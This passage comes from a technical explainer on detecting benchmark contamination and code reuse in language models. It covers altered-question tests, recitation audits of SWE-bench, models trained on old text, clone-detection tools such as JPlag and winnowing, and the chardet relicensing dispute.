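Agreement also didn't follow the effect on test scores. Mistral gained the most on the English test, with hardly any change in agreement, while Qwen gained the least. Qwen's starting value is also unreliable, since its standard deviation over three runs was 0.117, more than the value itself. Abbas and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic and say that it can't establish what was in the training data. An outsider would also have no clean copy of the model for comparison.

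### Rewritten coding problems

Because programming tasks have no answer options to swap, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the task itself in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They had GPT-5 alter one piece of logic in a benchmark's solution, then describe the new program in nearly the same words as the original task. Functions A and D from the first section differ in a similar way, although two things change at once: A sums the squares of even numbers, and D sums the cubes of odd numbers. A model that writes A when asked for D has followed a familiar pattern instead of the request.

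They measure this with an index:

HMI = similarity × relative drop

The similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the model's answers to the rewritten tasks with the original solutions, in both code structure and wording. The relative drop is 1 minus the accuracy on rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, or zero if accuracy rises. Multiplying the two means that similar code alone doesn't count against a model. This is sensible because a correct answer to a rewritten task looks very much like the original solution.

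Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 30.8% of the original tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, but about 17% of the rewritten ones. The relative drop of 0.444, multiplied by the similarity of 0.213, gives an index of 0.095. On MBPP+, which has easier tasks, the relative drop was 0.013.

Rewording alone doesn't explain the drops. When GPT-5 reworded the BigCodeBench tasks without changing their requirements, the average relative drop across models was 0.054, compared with 0.459 for the changes in logic.

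Zhang and colleagues state that the index does not show whether a task was in the training data, and one of their experiments confirms this. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on some BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others that they had held out. The index on the held-out tasks rose from 0.072 to 0.182, so habits learned from similar tasks can evidently raise it too. A low index is also poor evidence that a task was absent from the training data. The largest general-purpose Qwen 2.5 model tested had an index of zero on MBPP+, which means that it could adapt when the task changed. But code for exercises this simple is so common that Qwen's closed corpus very likely contains equivalents of many of them.

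### When the new question is harder

A lower score on altered questions may also mean that the alteration made them harder. Four programmers who compared the tasks for Zhang and colleagues judged 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites to be about as difficult as the originals, 11% harder and 10% easier. That is reassuring, but an unusual requirement that is no harder for a programmer may still be harder for any model that learned from ordinary code, whether or not it saw the benchmark.

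Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, give two examples of faulty alterations. In the first, the original question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, but the altered version asks the much broader question of how this reaction compares with other neutralization reactions. In the second, the original asks at what age people can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. The altered version adds that the person is in the United States, which makes the original answer wrong, so a model that answers the altered question correctly would lose the point.

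Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions on ten models, before and after training the models on the original test items. They measured fidelity, which is the share of questions that a clean model answers correctly in both the original and altered versions or incorrectly in both. They also measured resistance, which is the share of altered questions whose result stays the same after the model is trained on the originals.

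Translating MMLU into Chinese had a fidelity of 0.761, so it changed the clean models' results on almost a quarter of the questions. After mild contamination, the translated version's resistance was 0.880, almost the same as the 0.882 for the original questions. But on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, translation raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966. No method that kept the meaning of the questions improved resistance on every benchmark. Methods that replaced the questions with new ones on the same subjects raised resistance further, to as much as 0.97 on MMLU, but their fidelity was only about 0.66 to 0.70.

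### Correcting for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deal with difficulty by looking at how other models perform. Their method takes four steps:

1. Choose a second benchmark that resembles the original and a set of other models for comparison.
2. Run those models on both benchmarks and fit a curve that relates the two scores.
3. Use the curve to predict the tested model's original score from its score on the second benchmark.
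4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and resample the models and questions to estimate how likely such a gap is by chance.

The prediction matches ranks. A model at the 40th percentile of the comparison models on the second benchmark should also be at about the 40th percentile on the original:

δ = S(M) − F⁻¹(F₂(S₂(M)))

S and S₂ are the scores of model M on the original and second benchmarks. F₂ converts a score on the second benchmark into a percentile, F⁻¹ converts the percentile into a score on the original, and δ is the unexplained gap.

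In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark and 72% on the original. The original is harder, and models that score 60% on the second benchmark typically score only 37% on the original. The unexplained gap is therefore 35 points, much larger than the 12-point difference between the model's two scores.

What a gap means depends on the second benchmark. A gap suggests that the model depends on the original wording if the second benchmark rephrases the same questions, or that it memorized items if the questions are new but of the same kind. A gap against a different benchmark for the same skill could reflect what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, or just a difference in format. For example, Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA result predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this is because GSM8K lets a model write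 out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required an immediate answer.

The method was tested on 61 usable models finetuned on test items, some in the original wording and some in paraphrases. The comparison with new questions detected 98% of the models, and the best rival method detected 71%. The comparison with reworded questions was less useful. On GSM8K, it missed exactly the models trained on paraphrases or for only one epoch, and accidental exposure is more likely to take those forms.

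ConStat's comparison with new questions found gaps of about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 7 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. These gaps are relative to other models, which may have been contaminated too. If every model had trained on the same popular exercises, the shared advantage would become part of the curve and no gap would appear. ConStat also needs many scored tasks, so an evaluator can't apply it to one finished program such as a compiler.

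### Asking models to recite

A more direct approach is to ask a model for the test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large test of this kind from February. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a problem description and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the change it writes. The projects and their fixes are public.

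OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, tests and human-written fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. In some prompts, it wrote the opening words of the model's answer. A separate model rated how much new information each reply contained, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

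OpenAI published one case for each model, and the three are not equally convincing.

In the strongest case, Gemini was given only the task number of a problem in the web framework Django. It described the problem and reproduced the fix, including the line numbers and the changed pattern for checking usernames. It would be very hard to work this out from a task number.

GPT-5.2's prompt included part of the description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and supplied the condition `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition before the lines that look for the username under another field name, while Django's developers put it after them. As a result, GPT-5.2's version could reject valid logins on sites that identify users by email address.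 The condition also follows fairly naturally from the hint in the prompt.

Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix deleted those lines, which come from the earlier version of Astropy that the benchmark gives to every model. The quotation therefore shows that Claude had learned Astropy's source code, but not that it had seen the fix.

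The audit also includes evidence that doesn't depend on recitation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess that it was introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2 (it was introduced in 4.1). This is good evidence that the model used information about later versions of Django, possibly from release notes rather than the fix itself.

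Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the models could recite or how many points the exposure added to their scores.

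OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit looked for faulty tasks, but its figures also have some bearing on recall. The best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks to be broken, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they judged broken. Lax tests were the main complaint for only about 69 of the 249, so some of those passes were on tasks with misleading instructions or with tests that demanded unstated details. An evaluator looking for recall could start with these tasks, though a model can sometimes guess such details from the surrounding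 code.

### Why a failed recital means little

GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and access to the answers it was looking for. Someone who asks once and gets nothing useful learns much less. The same limitation applies to the recall prompt that the maintainer of chardet, a Python library covered later, gave Claude.

Even a thorough recall test can fail to detect training on test material if the model learned it in another form. Yao and colleagues tested how much of the original answer options their models could reproduce when given MMLU questions. LLaMA3-8B scored 10% on this recall test before any extra training and 73% after training on the English test items. After training on translations, it scored only 2% to 5%, less than the clean model, although its MMLU score had risen. Abbas and colleagues got similarly weak results when they hid one of the wrong options and asked models to fill it in.

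A recital test also looks for text, and a programmer can reuse a design without remembering a line of the original.

### New tasks and private tasks

A model can't recite a task written after its training ended. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used this fact to study GPT-4, whose stated training cutoff was September 2021. They collected 6,738 CodeForces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often GitHub repositories mentioned each one.

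For the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. For the newer problems, the estimated association was zero, with an interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. That interval excludes 4.5%, so the smaller number of new problems doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 also failed all 73 newer problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles.

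The link between scores and mentions on GitHub is better evidence than a fall in scores on newer problems, which can differ in other ways. The inputs in the public CodeForces tests, for example, had become longer. Roberts and colleagues still can't rule out some other factor that affects both exposure and performance. They also asked the models to give the titles of problems from their numbers, and found no link between this ability and mentions on GitHub, so a recall test alone would have missed the pattern.

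A task's date only rules out earlier copies of that task. If someone published D tomorrow as a new exercise, a model trained today could already have learned A and would only need to change two characters to solve D. Competition problems are often new only in this sense, and most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's data shared only an algorithm with the test problem. A problem setter who disguises a known method writes a new text that has an older semantic duplicate, and may not know about the duplicate.

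OpenAI recommends privately written tests, which prevent the kind of recall that it found in SWE-bench Verified. They help less with large software projects. An evaluator can write a new, secret set of tests for a C compiler, but the training corpus will still contain the source code of compilers that would pass many of them. Private tests are also expensive to write. According to Sun and colleagues, the 448 expert-written science questions in the GPQA benchmark cost more than $120,000. Outsiders can't check secret questions, and an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to its developer.

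### Unfamiliar programming languages

Evaluators can also move a task into a language in which the model has seen few or no solutions. *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024) describes a C version of MBPP's Python tasks, made partly to reduce the risk of memorized answers. The researchers acknowledge that some risk remains, but they take the models' frequent mistakes as a sign that the models were writing code from scratch.

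That inference is weak, because a translation from memory can also fail. A model that remembered a Python solution and translated it literally into C could easily produce the faulty sphere function from the first section. For future work, the researchers suggest a better test, comparing a model's C code with a direct translation of the Python solution. A close match would be a reason to suspect reuse, although most correct programs for very simple tasks look alike.

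A model can't copy existing code in an invented language if the language's documentation and examples are also new. But it can still remember a Python solution and translate it using the documentation. Success would show that the model can learn a language quickly, but not that it found the algorithm itself. Failure is ambiguous too, since the model may know the algorithm but get the syntax wrong. An evaluator could distinguish between not knowing the algorithm and getting the syntax wrong by also giving the model a Python solution and asking only for a translation. If the score barely changes with the solution provided, finding the algorithm was not the main obstacle.

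### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers restrict the training corpus instead of the task. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. No programming language in use today existed then, so the model can't have learned Python from that text.

Keeping later material out is difficult, however. Old books may have modern introductions, and some have the wrong date in library records. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that contained anachronistic phrases, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. A model is unlikely to learn Python from such stray facts, but they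 could spoil a test of whether it can predict later discoveries.

Developers of models with a historical cutoff date have checked for leaks in several ways. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong one doesn't rule one out, since a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff. It avoids questions because the answers depend on the ability to follow instructions as well as on knowledge. Instead, it measures how well the model predicts historical records of each year, taken from histories compiled after 1840. Predictions got worse for later years, but the same happened with other models of old text whose corpora did not end in 1840, so the decline doesn't identify the cutoff by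 itself.

These models have produced modest results as tests of originality. 张 describes an experiment by Michael Hla, who gave a model trained on pre-1900 text the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but most of its attempts failed. Models limited to old text are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and learn from poor scans, so their failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same observations.

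The programming results are more direct evidence about reuse. Levine and colleagues showed their models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions as examples, then gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they solved a few problems and slowly improved with scale. All the correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples.

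In the published example, the prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task is to write the decoder. The model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts, a model that copied the encoder and varied a character or two might also have produced the minus sign.

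## Code clone detection

An evaluator who suspects a particular source can compare the finished code with it. Tools for this existed long before language models. Some find duplicated code in large systems, where programmers must fix a bug in every copy, and others catch students who copy each other's homework. Researchers call two pieces of code clones if they match in text, structure or function.

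### Four types of clone

Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, sort clones into four types:

- Type I clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments.
- Type II clones have the same structure, but names, data types and literal values (numbers or text written into the code) may differ too.
- Type III clones are copies with further changes, such as added, altered or deleted statements.
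- Type IV clones perform the same computation with different syntax.

Of the four small functions in the first section, A and its renamed copy B are Type II clones. A and D are also Type II clones because they differ only in two numbers, even though D computes something else. A and its Rust translation C are Type IV clones, if the definition can extend across languages. Only Type IV requires two pieces of code to do the same thing. This makes sense for maintenance, since a programmer who finds a bug in A should probably check D too. For an evaluator looking for reuse of a solution, a lower type number isn't stronger evidence.

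The boundaries are also vague. Roy and Cordy describe an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones a tool had found. For Type IV, detectors have to approximate, because no program can decide in general whether two other programs compute the same thing.

### Structural tokens

JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector for programming assignments, first turns each program into a list of structural tokens. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, chose tokens that are hard for a plagiarist to change. JPlag discards names, spacing and comments, and records events such as the start of a method, an assignment or the end of a loop. With similar rules for Python, function A would become roughly this list:

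begin method, assign, begin for, begin if, assign, end if, end for, return, end method

B and D would produce exactly the same list. JPlag then compares two lists in three steps, a method called greedy string tiling:

1. Find the longest run of unmarked tokens that occurs in both programs.
2. Mark the run in both, so that no later match can use those tokens.
3. Repeat until no remaining run reaches a minimum length.

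The similarity of programs P and Q is the share of all their tokens that these runs cover:

sim(P, Q) = 2 × covered / (|P| + |Q|)

|P| and |Q| are the lengths of the two lists, and "covered" is the total length of the matching runs. If a 900-token program contains a full copy of a 100-token program, the matches cover all of the small program but only 11% of the large one, and the formula gives 20%. JPlag therefore also reports a maximum similarity, the larger of the two coverages, which is 100% here. According to JPlag's *Match ranking* help page, this is useful when the programs differ greatly in size.

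The same help page defines average similarity as the plain average of the two coverages, which would be 56% in this example, not 20%. Recent versions of JPlag seem to weight the coverages by length instead. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, report one comparison with an average of 21.8% and a maximum of 45.2%. The larger coverage can be at most twice the plain average, or 43.6% here, so JPlag must have weighted the two by length. Anyone who cites a JPlag score should say which measure it is.

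JPlag's result also depends on its minimum match length, which was 9 tokens in the original version and is 12 for Python in the version that Moumoula and colleagues used. At 12, JPlag would find no match between A and B, since neither function is that long. In full-sized programs, the minimum prevents chance matches between common short patterns.

In the original evaluation, JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of 77 plagiarised programs, including many that volunteers had written to deceive it. Automated disguises are more effective. If a tool inserts a useless statement after at most every 11 tokens of a copy, no run of matching tokens reaches JPlag's minimum of 12, and the similarity falls to zero. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) tested two defences. One removes useless statements and puts the rest in a standard order before the comparison,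 and the other joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. The defences widened the median gap in similarity between copies and unrelated programs by up to 99.65 percentage points when the copies were disguised with inserted statements, but by at most 19 points when a language model had rewritten them.

How far a rewrite departs from the original depends partly on the instructions. Moumoula and colleagues asked five AI agents to rewrite a face-swapping program in the same language. When the agents had to keep the file layout and rewrite line by line with new names, the median similarity was 64%. It fell to 22% when they were told to redesign the program from scratch.

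### Fingerprints

MOSS, another plagiarism detector, uses a method from *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) designed for large collections of documents. Storing every n-gram would take too much space, so winnowing keeps only some of them as fingerprints. To detect copying, it must keep the same ones from the original and the copy. Keeping every tenth n-gram would fail, because adding a single character at the start of the copy would shift all the positions.

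Winnowing first removes irrelevant differences, for example by replacing every variable name with the same symbol. It then hashes each run of k characters or tokens, slides a window of w hashes along the sequence, and keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. Neighbouring windows often share their smallest hash, so few fingerprints remain. In one example, a text of 21 letters has 17 runs of five letters, and windows of four hashes leave only five fingerprints.

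Winnowing always matches a shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens. A run of that length contains w consecutive hashes, a complete window, so winnowing picks the same smallest hash from that window in both documents. With k = 5 and w = 4, it finds every shared run of eight or more tokens, ignores every run shorter than five, and may find runs of five to seven.

With these settings, replacing all names with one symbol makes B identical to A. D still shares its first 19 tokens with A, so winnowing is certain to match them too. C and A share only the five tokens that test for even numbers, and winnowing might miss those.

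Fingerprints don't depend much on the order of statements, which helps detect paraphrased code. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) compared ways of scoring k-grams from code that language models had reworded. Measures that counted shared k-grams regardless of order worked much better than edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Edit distance averaged 0.276 on the researchers' combined score.

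### Syntax trees and data flow

A parser can also represent code as a syntax tree, in which a loop is a branch that contains the statements inside it. CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed to score generated code against a reference solution, combines such trees with other comparisons:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores. The first, BLEU, measures n-gram overlap. The second counts matching tokens but gives the programming language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The third, Match_ast, is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring the leaves, which hold names and values. The fourth, Match_df, does the same for data flow, which records the variables that each variable's value comes from. Match_ast and Match_df both ignore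 variable names. The four weights add up to 1, and people often set each to 0.25.

Comparing data flow can catch mistakes that the tree comparison misses. In one of the researchers' examples, a function returns x when it should return y. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs because the returned value comes from the wrong variable.

For the small functions, with A as the reference, the formula gives about these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

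| Part | A and B | A and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n-gram overlap (BLEU) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Weighted word overlap | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Syntax tree | 1 | 1 |
| Data flow | 1 | 1 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The structural parts correctly ignore the new names in B, but they also ignore the two changed numbers in D, because numbers are neither branches of the tree nor variables. Only the text parts distinguish B from D, and they wrongly score D higher.

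TSED, another measure that Meeus and colleagues tried, counts the edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the other. It could detect the changed numbers if it compared them, but it would still score D as nearly identical to A.

These methods are little help in finding semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues used a code clone tool that included both a Type II comparison and CodeBLEU, and it caught only about 0.2% of their MBPP duplicates.

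### Embeddings and language-model judges

Learned methods don't need a rule for each kind of change. Some researchers train a model to give clones similar embeddings, and others ask a language model whether two pieces of code match. A language model judge should be able to tell D from A, as in the search for test items, but an embedding may not.

Judges can be accurate, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) tested five models with four prompts each. The best F1 score was 0.943, from OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral scored 0.934 with one prompt and 0.474 with another, and even the steadiest model's scores differed by 0.17 between its best and worst prompts. Some of this variation may come from the word "clone". A judge that follows the usual definitions should call D a clone of A, but a judge asked whether the two behave identically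 should say no.

### Doubtful labels

Many published scores for learned detectors come from BigCloneBench, a collection of millions of pairs of Java methods. To build it, researchers picked 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched open-source projects for methods that might perform them. Human judges decided whether each method performed the task. A program then paired the accepted methods for each task and labelled every pair a clone, without any judge comparing the two methods.

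The judges were allowed to accept methods that also did other things, so a method that installs a program and one that backs up a database could count as clones because each copies a file. This does little harm when researchers use the collection for its original purpose, testing tools that find textual clones. But it is a serious problem for the pairs with little textual similarity, which researchers later adopted as examples of Type IV clones.

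Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, had people examine 406 of these pairs. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs (interval 91.5% to 96.2%) don't have the same main function, and that the wrong labels could affect results in 128 of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench. Many of those papers report F1 scores above 0.9. High scores are possible because the labels can be predicted in other ways. Yu and colleagues, whose work they cite, did well on the benchmark with a simple linear model that matched the names in the code.

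A detector that has learned such shortcuts is likely to fail on new kinds of code. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers which found that neural clone detectors generalize poorly to functions unlike those in their training data. Results on public benchmarks also may not hold for private code. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) compared embedding models on public datasets and on a company's C and C++ code, and no model was best on all of them.

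### Clones across programming languages

Token and tree methods need a shared representation to compare code in two languages. JPlag has a separate front end for each language, and a Python parser can't read Rust. Even if both front ends used the same tokens, the token lists for A and C would have almost nothing in common, because A would become a loop, a condition and an assignment, while C would become a chain of function calls.

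One approach converts the syntax trees of different languages to a common form, as *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* (2026) does before matching them as graphs. This removes differences in how parsers name the same construct, but A still has an explicit loop and C doesn't. Another approach compares the intermediate representations that compilers translate programs into. These consist of simple steps such as comparisons, jumps and additions, so an iterator chain can become an ordinary loop. Hu and colleagues mention LC³, a 2026 method that uses sequences of such instructions to compare long programs in different languages. The two languages still need compilers that produce comparable instructions, which Python and Rust normally don't have. D would also remain very similar to A.

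Cross-language embeddings learn from pairs of programs that solve the same problem, so they don't need a common grammar. They currently seem to work better than general language models. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which even advanced language models struggled to recognize equivalent code in different languages, and dedicated embedding models also did better in its own comparison.

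The training and test pairs usually come from programming contests. The benchmark in *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* has 88,568 solutions to 1,380 contest problems. Two solutions in different languages count as clones only if they solve the same problem. *Learning Spectral Representations of Code through Latent Graph Learning* (2026) uses the same rule for six pairings of Python, Java, C++ and C#, with 5,000 clone pairs and 5,000 non-clone pairs for each.

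These labels are much more reliable than BigCloneBench's because the contest website has tested the solutions. But a detector can easily reject most of the non-clones because the two programs do such different things, such as handling graphs and handling text. Few pairs resemble A and D, which differ only in a detail that changes the answer, so a high score doesn't show that a detector would reject that pair.

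A good test would also measure the effects of new languages and new problems separately. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) does this with models trained on pairs of Python and Java programs. One test pairs Rust with Java, Python or Ruby on familiar kinds of problems, and another uses problems from a different source. A detector used to compare a Rust compiler with a C++ one has to handle both a new language and a new problem at once.

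*Launder-Bench* is closer to that situation because it uses whole repositories. An AI agent first described what each part of a real project did and wrote tests for it. The researchers then hid the source, and the agent used the description to rebuild the project, sometimes in another programming language, until it passed the tests. Detectors had to distinguish pairs of projects that shared a source from pairs of independent projects in the same field.

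UniXcoder, a code embedding model, did best among the detectors that could handle every pair, with an AUROC of 0.661 (0.5 is guessing). It reached 0.834 when both the original and the rewrite were in Java, so translation seems to remove much of the remaining signal. Comparing the sets of tokens in the two projects gave an AUROC of 0.288, because the rewrites typically shared less vocabulary with their sources than independent projects did.

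### Searching without a suspect

All these methods need something to compare the code with. JPlag compares every pair of programs in a set, which is practical for a university course, where 500 programs make 124,750 pairs. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's code has a source anywhere has to search all public code. At that scale, fingerprints still find only shared wording, and embeddings return many false matches.

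Hu and colleagues also tested a small version of this search by giving each detector a rewrite and 20 candidate projects, including the true source. UniXcoder ranked the true source first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Because some candidate always ranks first, they also required the score between the rewrite and its source to exceed the highest score between the source and any known independent project in the same field. UniXcoder met both conditions for only 1% of the rewrites.

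At this stricter threshold, UniXcoder flagged 2.3% of the related pairs and 0.4% of the independent ones. At those rates, a search of 1,000 independent projects in the same field would produce about four false matches, with a 2.3% chance of flagging the real source. The real source may also be missing from the collection. In 20 trials without it, UniXcoder returned a wrong project twice and CodeBERT, another embedding model, five times.

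### Similar code without copying

Two programs can be clones without either being copied from the other. Roy and Cordy point out that two programmers may write Type IV clones independently. Short programs written independently can also match in structure. In one of JPlag's original tests, 60 students had written a program to multiply permutations, with an average length of 43 lines. With its default settings, JPlag found four of the six plagiarised pairs but also flagged about seven pairs of students who had not copied, because the task left few ways to write the program.

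The contest benchmarks do not distinguish copied code from independent work. *Learning Spectral Representations of Code* selects solutions by different users, so most of its clones are probably independent work. A detector trained on them learns to match independent solutions, which someone investigating copying would want it to reject.

Low similarity doesn't establish independence either, although the maintainer of chardet cited a low JPlag score as evidence of it. In another experiment, Moumoula and colleagues had three agents each redesign six Python projects three times, with access to the original code. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 had an average similarity below 25%, and 22 scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest score between rewrites of different projects. Scores also varied greatly between identical runs. One agent's three rewrites of the same project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%, so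 someone who wanted a low score could repeat the rewrite and publish only the lowest-scoring version.

The researchers then looked for traces that JPlag ignores, such as unusual strings, numerical constants, settings and the names of imported libraries. On average, the rewrites kept 44.5% of these details, far more than unrelated projects shared. But one of the researchers had written an independent version of each project from a description and tests, and those versions contained 49.7% of the same details. Some overlap is expected without copying, since any face-swapping program is likely to use the same few image libraries. The study can't rule out that a useful trace exists, because it had only one independent version of each project, all written by the same person.

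In this study, only the record of the agents' sessions revealed access to the original. For code that a model may have learned in training, the corresponding record is the training corpus, which outsiders usually can't see.

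## The chardet rewrite

The best-documented use of clone tools on AI-written software involves chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detector to Python, and released it under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On March 2, 2026, Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence after rewriting the library with Claude in five days.

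Two days later, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because Blanchard had had "ample exposure" to the old code. Blanchard conceded that the rewrite was not done in a clean room, where the writers never see the original. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Blanchard nevertheless argued that measurements of the new code could show its independence directly. Blanchard later published more measurements, an access log and the session transcripts. Blanchard is a party to the dispute and chose which comparisons to run, but anyone can repeat them because the tools and the old versions are public.

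### The similarity scores

The first measurement uses git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line of a file. It attributes 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 to Pilgrim and none of 7.0.0, even with its most aggressive search for copied lines. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but small edits can change the attribution. If a programmer turned function A from the first section into B by renaming everything, git blame would attribute all six lines to that programmer. It also attributes all 3,931 lines of 7.0.0 to Blanchard, although Claude generated the code.

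Blanchard also ran JPlag, which compares structural tokens, and Copydetect, which uses winnowing and scores each file separately. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08 | 99.11 | 93.75 | 100 |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30 | 80.05 | 67.35 | 100 |
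| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 3.30 | 59.21 |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.04% average sounds like the strongest result, but it could never have been high. Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, JPlag found three matches of 18, 15 and 14 tokens, or 47 in total. Since the maximum is the matched share of the smaller program and the average is weighted by length, the percentages give the lengths:

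Length of 7.0.0 = 47 / 0.0130 ≈ 3,600 tokens

Combined length = 2 × 47 / 0.0004 ≈ 235,000 tokens

If every token of 7.0.0 had come from 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3% (2 × 3,600 / 235,000). The maximum would have been 100%, so the reported maximum of 1.30% is the informative figure.

Blanchard's average fits the weighted formula from Prechelt and colleagues, because the plain mean of the two coverages would be about 0.66%.

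Blanchard calls 6.0.0 a derivative of the earlier code, but someone who saw only its average similarity to 5.2.0 might have taken it for a new program. JPlag matched 80.05% of 5.2.0 because Blanchard carried the detection code forward, but the average was only 3.30% because 6.0.0 also contained so much new code. If 5.2.0 is n tokens long, the combined length must be 2 × 0.8005n / 0.033, or about 48.5n, which makes 6.0.0 more than 47 times as long as 5.2.0. By Blanchard's line counts, however, the package grew only about sevenfold. JPlag may have included files outside the package, or the new language tables may produce more tokens per line.

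The matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 look harmless. JPlag matched two blocks of import statements, two pieces of command-line setup, and a list of language codes with an unrelated series of variable assignments. Copydetect's 59% match is a three-line file that starts the command-line tool and looks much the same in any Python package.

The published table does not compare 7.0.0 directly with 5.2.0. That comparison would be useful because, according to Blanchard, 5.2.0 was the latest version when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude would have learned that version or earlier ones. Comparing 7.0.0 with 6.0.0 is not a full substitute, because about a fifth of 5.2.0 has no JPlag match in 6.0.0.

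### Reuse that the scores miss

At Blanchard's request, Claude copied three sets of data from the old files into the new code: each encoding's era, the languages that use it, and the characters that can replace others in older encodings. None of JPlag's three matches reflects this reuse. The replacement characters, for example, moved from a chain of conditions into dictionaries, and JPlag ignores the values themselves. Blanchard may also have left the training scripts out of the comparison. He wrote nearly all of the files involved and regards the data as factual, so the reuse may not matter for the licence. But it shows that a score near zero does not rule out reuse.

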